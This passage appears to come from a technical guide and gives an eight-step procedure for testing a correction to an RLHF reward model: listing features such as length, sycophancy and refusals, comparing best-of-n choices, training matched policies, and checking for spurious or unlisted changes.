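1. **List what else could change.** Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Add formatting and refusals, and decide in advance how large a change in each would matter.
2. **Fit the correction on the policy's own answers.** Subtract each prompt's averages first. Then compare the spread of the scores before and after the correction, and rescale the corrected scores if the spread has changed.
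3. **Try best-of-n selection.** Let the original and corrected reward models choose from the same candidate answers, and compare the quality and listed features of their choices. This takes no training and exposed several of the failures above.
4. **Train matched policies.** Use the original reward in one set of short runs and the corrected reward in another, with the same settings and several random seeds. Measure the starting model too, so that the effects of the correction can be separated from those of reinforcement learning. Repeat with a starting model from a different family.
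5. **Measure quality without the reward model.** Use human comparisons and questions with known answers. Include questions answered in free text, since the multiple-choice test missed the loss of accuracy in the length experiment. Report separate results for prompts that need long answers.
6. **Identify the outcome.** Find the matching cell in the table of outcomes. If quality fell, repeat the correction at a quarter and half of its strength.
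7. **Repeat any surprising result.** With ten unrelated features and a 95% threshold for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change when nothing has. New random seeds will show whether the change is real.
8. **Search for features that aren't on the list.** Compare answers from the two policies to the same prompts, and look for words or habits that became more common after the correction. Add whatever turns up to the list before making the next correction.

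A developer with little computing power can stop after the third step if the reward model will be used only for best-of-n selection. Before reinforcement learning, the matched runs are worth the computing time because training can change a policy far more than selection does. Even then, a clean result means only that none of the listed features changed by more than the chosen amount.
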